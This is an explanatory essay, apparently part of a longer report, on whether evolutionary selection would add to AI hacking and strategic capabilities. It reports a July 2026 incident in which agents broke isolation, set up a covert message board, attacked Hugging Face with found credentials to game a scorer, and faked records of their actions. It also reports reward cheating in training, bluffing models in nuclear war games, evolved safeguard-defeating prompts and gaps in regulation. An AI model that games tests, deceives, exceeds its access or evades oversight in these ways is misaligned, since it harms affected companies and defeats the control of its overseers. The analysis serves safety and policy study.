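Someone who wants an AI system that can hack, deceive or plan a war does not need selection to get one. They could use an existing model as it is, fine-tune it on examples, or train it further by reinforcement learning. How much selection would add depends on what these methods can already achieve, which is a lot in hacking.

### What existing models can do

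The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

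In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10. These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody defended them and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the models access to the network and told them to attack.

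In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a browser and combined them so that opening a web page let it run commands on the computer. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, but it is based on working attacks against real software.

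The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes diverse datasets and reinforcement learning, and does not mention breeding. The section is only a few paragraphs long, so it may leave out smaller uses of selection, such as choosing training settings. But nothing in it suggests that Astra's hacking ability came from selection. AISI tested Mythos Preview's capabilities but did not report how Anthropic trained it.

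### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows what such agents can do together. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another.

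METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the internet. The next day, hundreds of agents began breaking into the company's systems, mainly to look for clues about the scoring program. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool, so the attack did not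 improve their scores.

The agents showed some of the abilities that someone selecting AI for strategic ability might want. They divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. At times they also coordinated badly and got in one another's way.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the internal model. According to its technical report, OpenAI trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. Reinforcement learning sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a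 reward. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the message board to training in which agents were meant to cooperate, which seems to have taught them to cooperate elsewhere too. OpenAI therefore attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning rather than to selection in a population. Because details are missing, outsiders can't rule out some role for selection.

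Something like selection happened on the message board, where agents tried out techniques and copied those that worked. A method for faking the record of an agent's actions spread until about 7 percent of the agents METR examined had used it. The agents were copying techniques, not themselves, so this was not an ecosystem scenario, although OpenAI calls the group an "ecosystem".

Further training can also reduce such behaviour. OpenAI built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added off-limits systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never tried. Astra is better at hacking, so greater ability did not lead to more disobedience in these tests.

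### Bluffing in simulated nuclear crises

Language models also bluff and plan against opponents without selection for those behaviours. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public statement and one of 30 private actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

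Claude kept its word 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. Once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than its statements. Against other models, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four games that had no deadline, but won six of the eight that had one. In one game with a deadline, it was restrained for most of the game, then launched a large nuclear attack after its opponent had come to expect restraint.

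The contrast in GPT-5.2's results comes from only twelve games. If deadlines made no difference, a split that lopsided would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The deadlines also appeared only in particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused the change. In two of the three cases where a model's action reached all-out nuclear war, the simulation had randomly added an accidental escalation to the action GPT-5.2 chose.

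Payne calls the deception spontaneous, but the game required a separate statement and action, which made deception an obvious option. The results show that models can predict an opponent and use a reputation for restraint against it, but not how they would do against a competent human strategist, because no people played. Payne also describes a 2025 study that put language models through evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. It compared the styles of existing models and did not breed new ones.

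### What each route requires

The routes differ mainly in the access and equipment they need.

| Route | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use an existing model | An account, or hardware that can run a downloaded model | The model may refuse, and its provider may notice |
| Fine-tune a model | Access to the weights and examples of skilled work | Good examples may be scarce or secret |
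| Reinforcement learning | Access to the weights, a lot of hardware and tasks that a computer can score | Realistic tasks are hard to build |
| Select prompts and scaffolds | An account and tasks that a computer can score | The underlying model limits what they can achieve |
| Select weights | Access to the weights, hardware that can run the model and tasks that a computer can score | It takes many attempts and may damage other skills |

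The obvious starting point for a small group is an existing model. Providers try to prevent such misuse. OpenAI reports that, in a test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limits Astra's advanced hacking abilities to approved users. No provider monitors the use of a model that anyone can download, and OpenAI expects such models to soon match the abilities seen in the Hugging Face attack.

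A state or large laboratory can afford reinforcement learning, which has already produced agents that break into well-protected systems. It would have little reason to replace reinforcement learning with selection, but might use selection to improve the resulting agents.

### Where selection has an advantage

Selection is most useful to someone who can use a strong model but cannot change its weights. They can evolve its prompts and scaffold through an ordinary paid account, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, using only a score from each trial. AISI notes that its tests understate what models can do because they use a simple scaffold and limit the amount of text per task.

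OpenAI's investigation shows how much the scaffold can matter. In tests after the attack, models' tendency to break into off-limits systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the scaffold and standing instructions from its public products. Someone selecting for successful attacks would be looking for changes that make models more dangerous, though they might not find any with such a large effect.

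Evolutionary search has also found prompts that defeat models' safeguards. In 2024, researchers at Meta and elsewhere described Rainbow Teaming, which uses MAP-Elites to collect a varied set of such prompts. They then used the prompts to make models more resistant. Developers can therefore run the search before attackers do. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers, then tests them with other attackers not used in training. In one test, a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

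A search through a paid account is also easy to notice, since it may involve thousands of refused requests. OpenAI makes its models more cautious for accounts that it considers risky. Someone with a downloaded model avoids this problem, but has less need to search for prompts because they can usually remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

Selection could matter more between rivals with equally good models. If two armed forces use the same model to plan cyberattacks, the one with the better scaffold may win. But selection would still have to beat simpler ways of improving a scaffold, such as the plain sampling that often matched evolution in Gideoni and colleagues' comparison.

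### Rules that count training compute

Improvements to prompts and scaffolds may also fall outside rules based on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. That total includes compute used for fine-tuning and other improvements before release. But a customer who evolves prompts afterwards does not change the model, so that compute probably does not count.

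Even if it did count, it would add very little. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token it processes. Suppose a breeder tests 1,000 scaffolds on a model with 100 billion active weights, and each test uses 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for its network attacks. The total is

$$2\times10^{11}\times10^{8}\times10^{3}=2\times10^{22}$$

operations, or one five-hundredth of the EU threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has the same weakness. Its threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and although the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it does not clearly include a search for better prompts.

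Changing a model's weights does not necessarily trigger the EU rules either. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A few days of tuning would normally use far less.

The EU rules still cover the original developer, whose model may have passed the threshold long before anyone used selection to improve a prompt for it. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers should test their models with the kinds of scaffold a realistic attacker could build. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if it is below the threshold. These measures can catch improvements from selection if developers keep retesting released models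 with the best scaffolds available, since a single test before release would miss improvements found later.

Private use is a larger gap in the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI used only for internal research. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to an armed force breeding agents for war.

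### Tests that resemble the real thing

Selection and reinforcement learning both need a large number of scored trials. Real wars can't be repeated for this purpose, so anyone using either method has to use a simulation, and comparing variants there still takes many games. Suppose one variant wins 55 percent of its games against a fixed opponent and another wins 50 percent. Each has to play about 540 games for the better one to have a 95 percent chance of finishing ahead. A population of twenty would then play 10,800 games per generation.

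The 21 games in Payne's tournament produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, or 37,000 per game. At that rate, one generation would produce about 400 million words. A well-funded laboratory could afford this, but the winners would be good at beating simulated leaders, who may behave differently from real ones. In all 21 games, no model chose even a minor concession. A laboratory that used those models as opponents would be selecting strategies that work against enemies who never settle, and it could not detect this mistake from the rising win rate.

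Hacking is much easier to test realistically. A copy of a browser has the same flaws as the one on a victim's computer, and the breeder can restore it after every attack. Defended networks are harder to copy because people are watching them. Agents bred on AISI's undefended networks would not be selected for avoiding alarms, so they might fail against a company with a competent security team. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

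Realistic tasks can still give misleading scores. Before the July attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Suppose all 198 are impossible and a breeder uses the test as a fitness score. Once the best variants solve the other 700 tasks, only cheating can raise their scores further, so selection would favour the variants that cheat best. Reinforcement learning on impossible tasks has the same problem.

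A breeder can reduce these errors by running most trials in a simulator and testing a few finalists in reality, as air-combat researchers did when they moved AI agents into a modified F-16. A hacking agent's final test can be on a real network, with the owner's consent. Military exercises can test some of the decisions of an agent that plans wars, but not how an enemy government would respond to a real attack.
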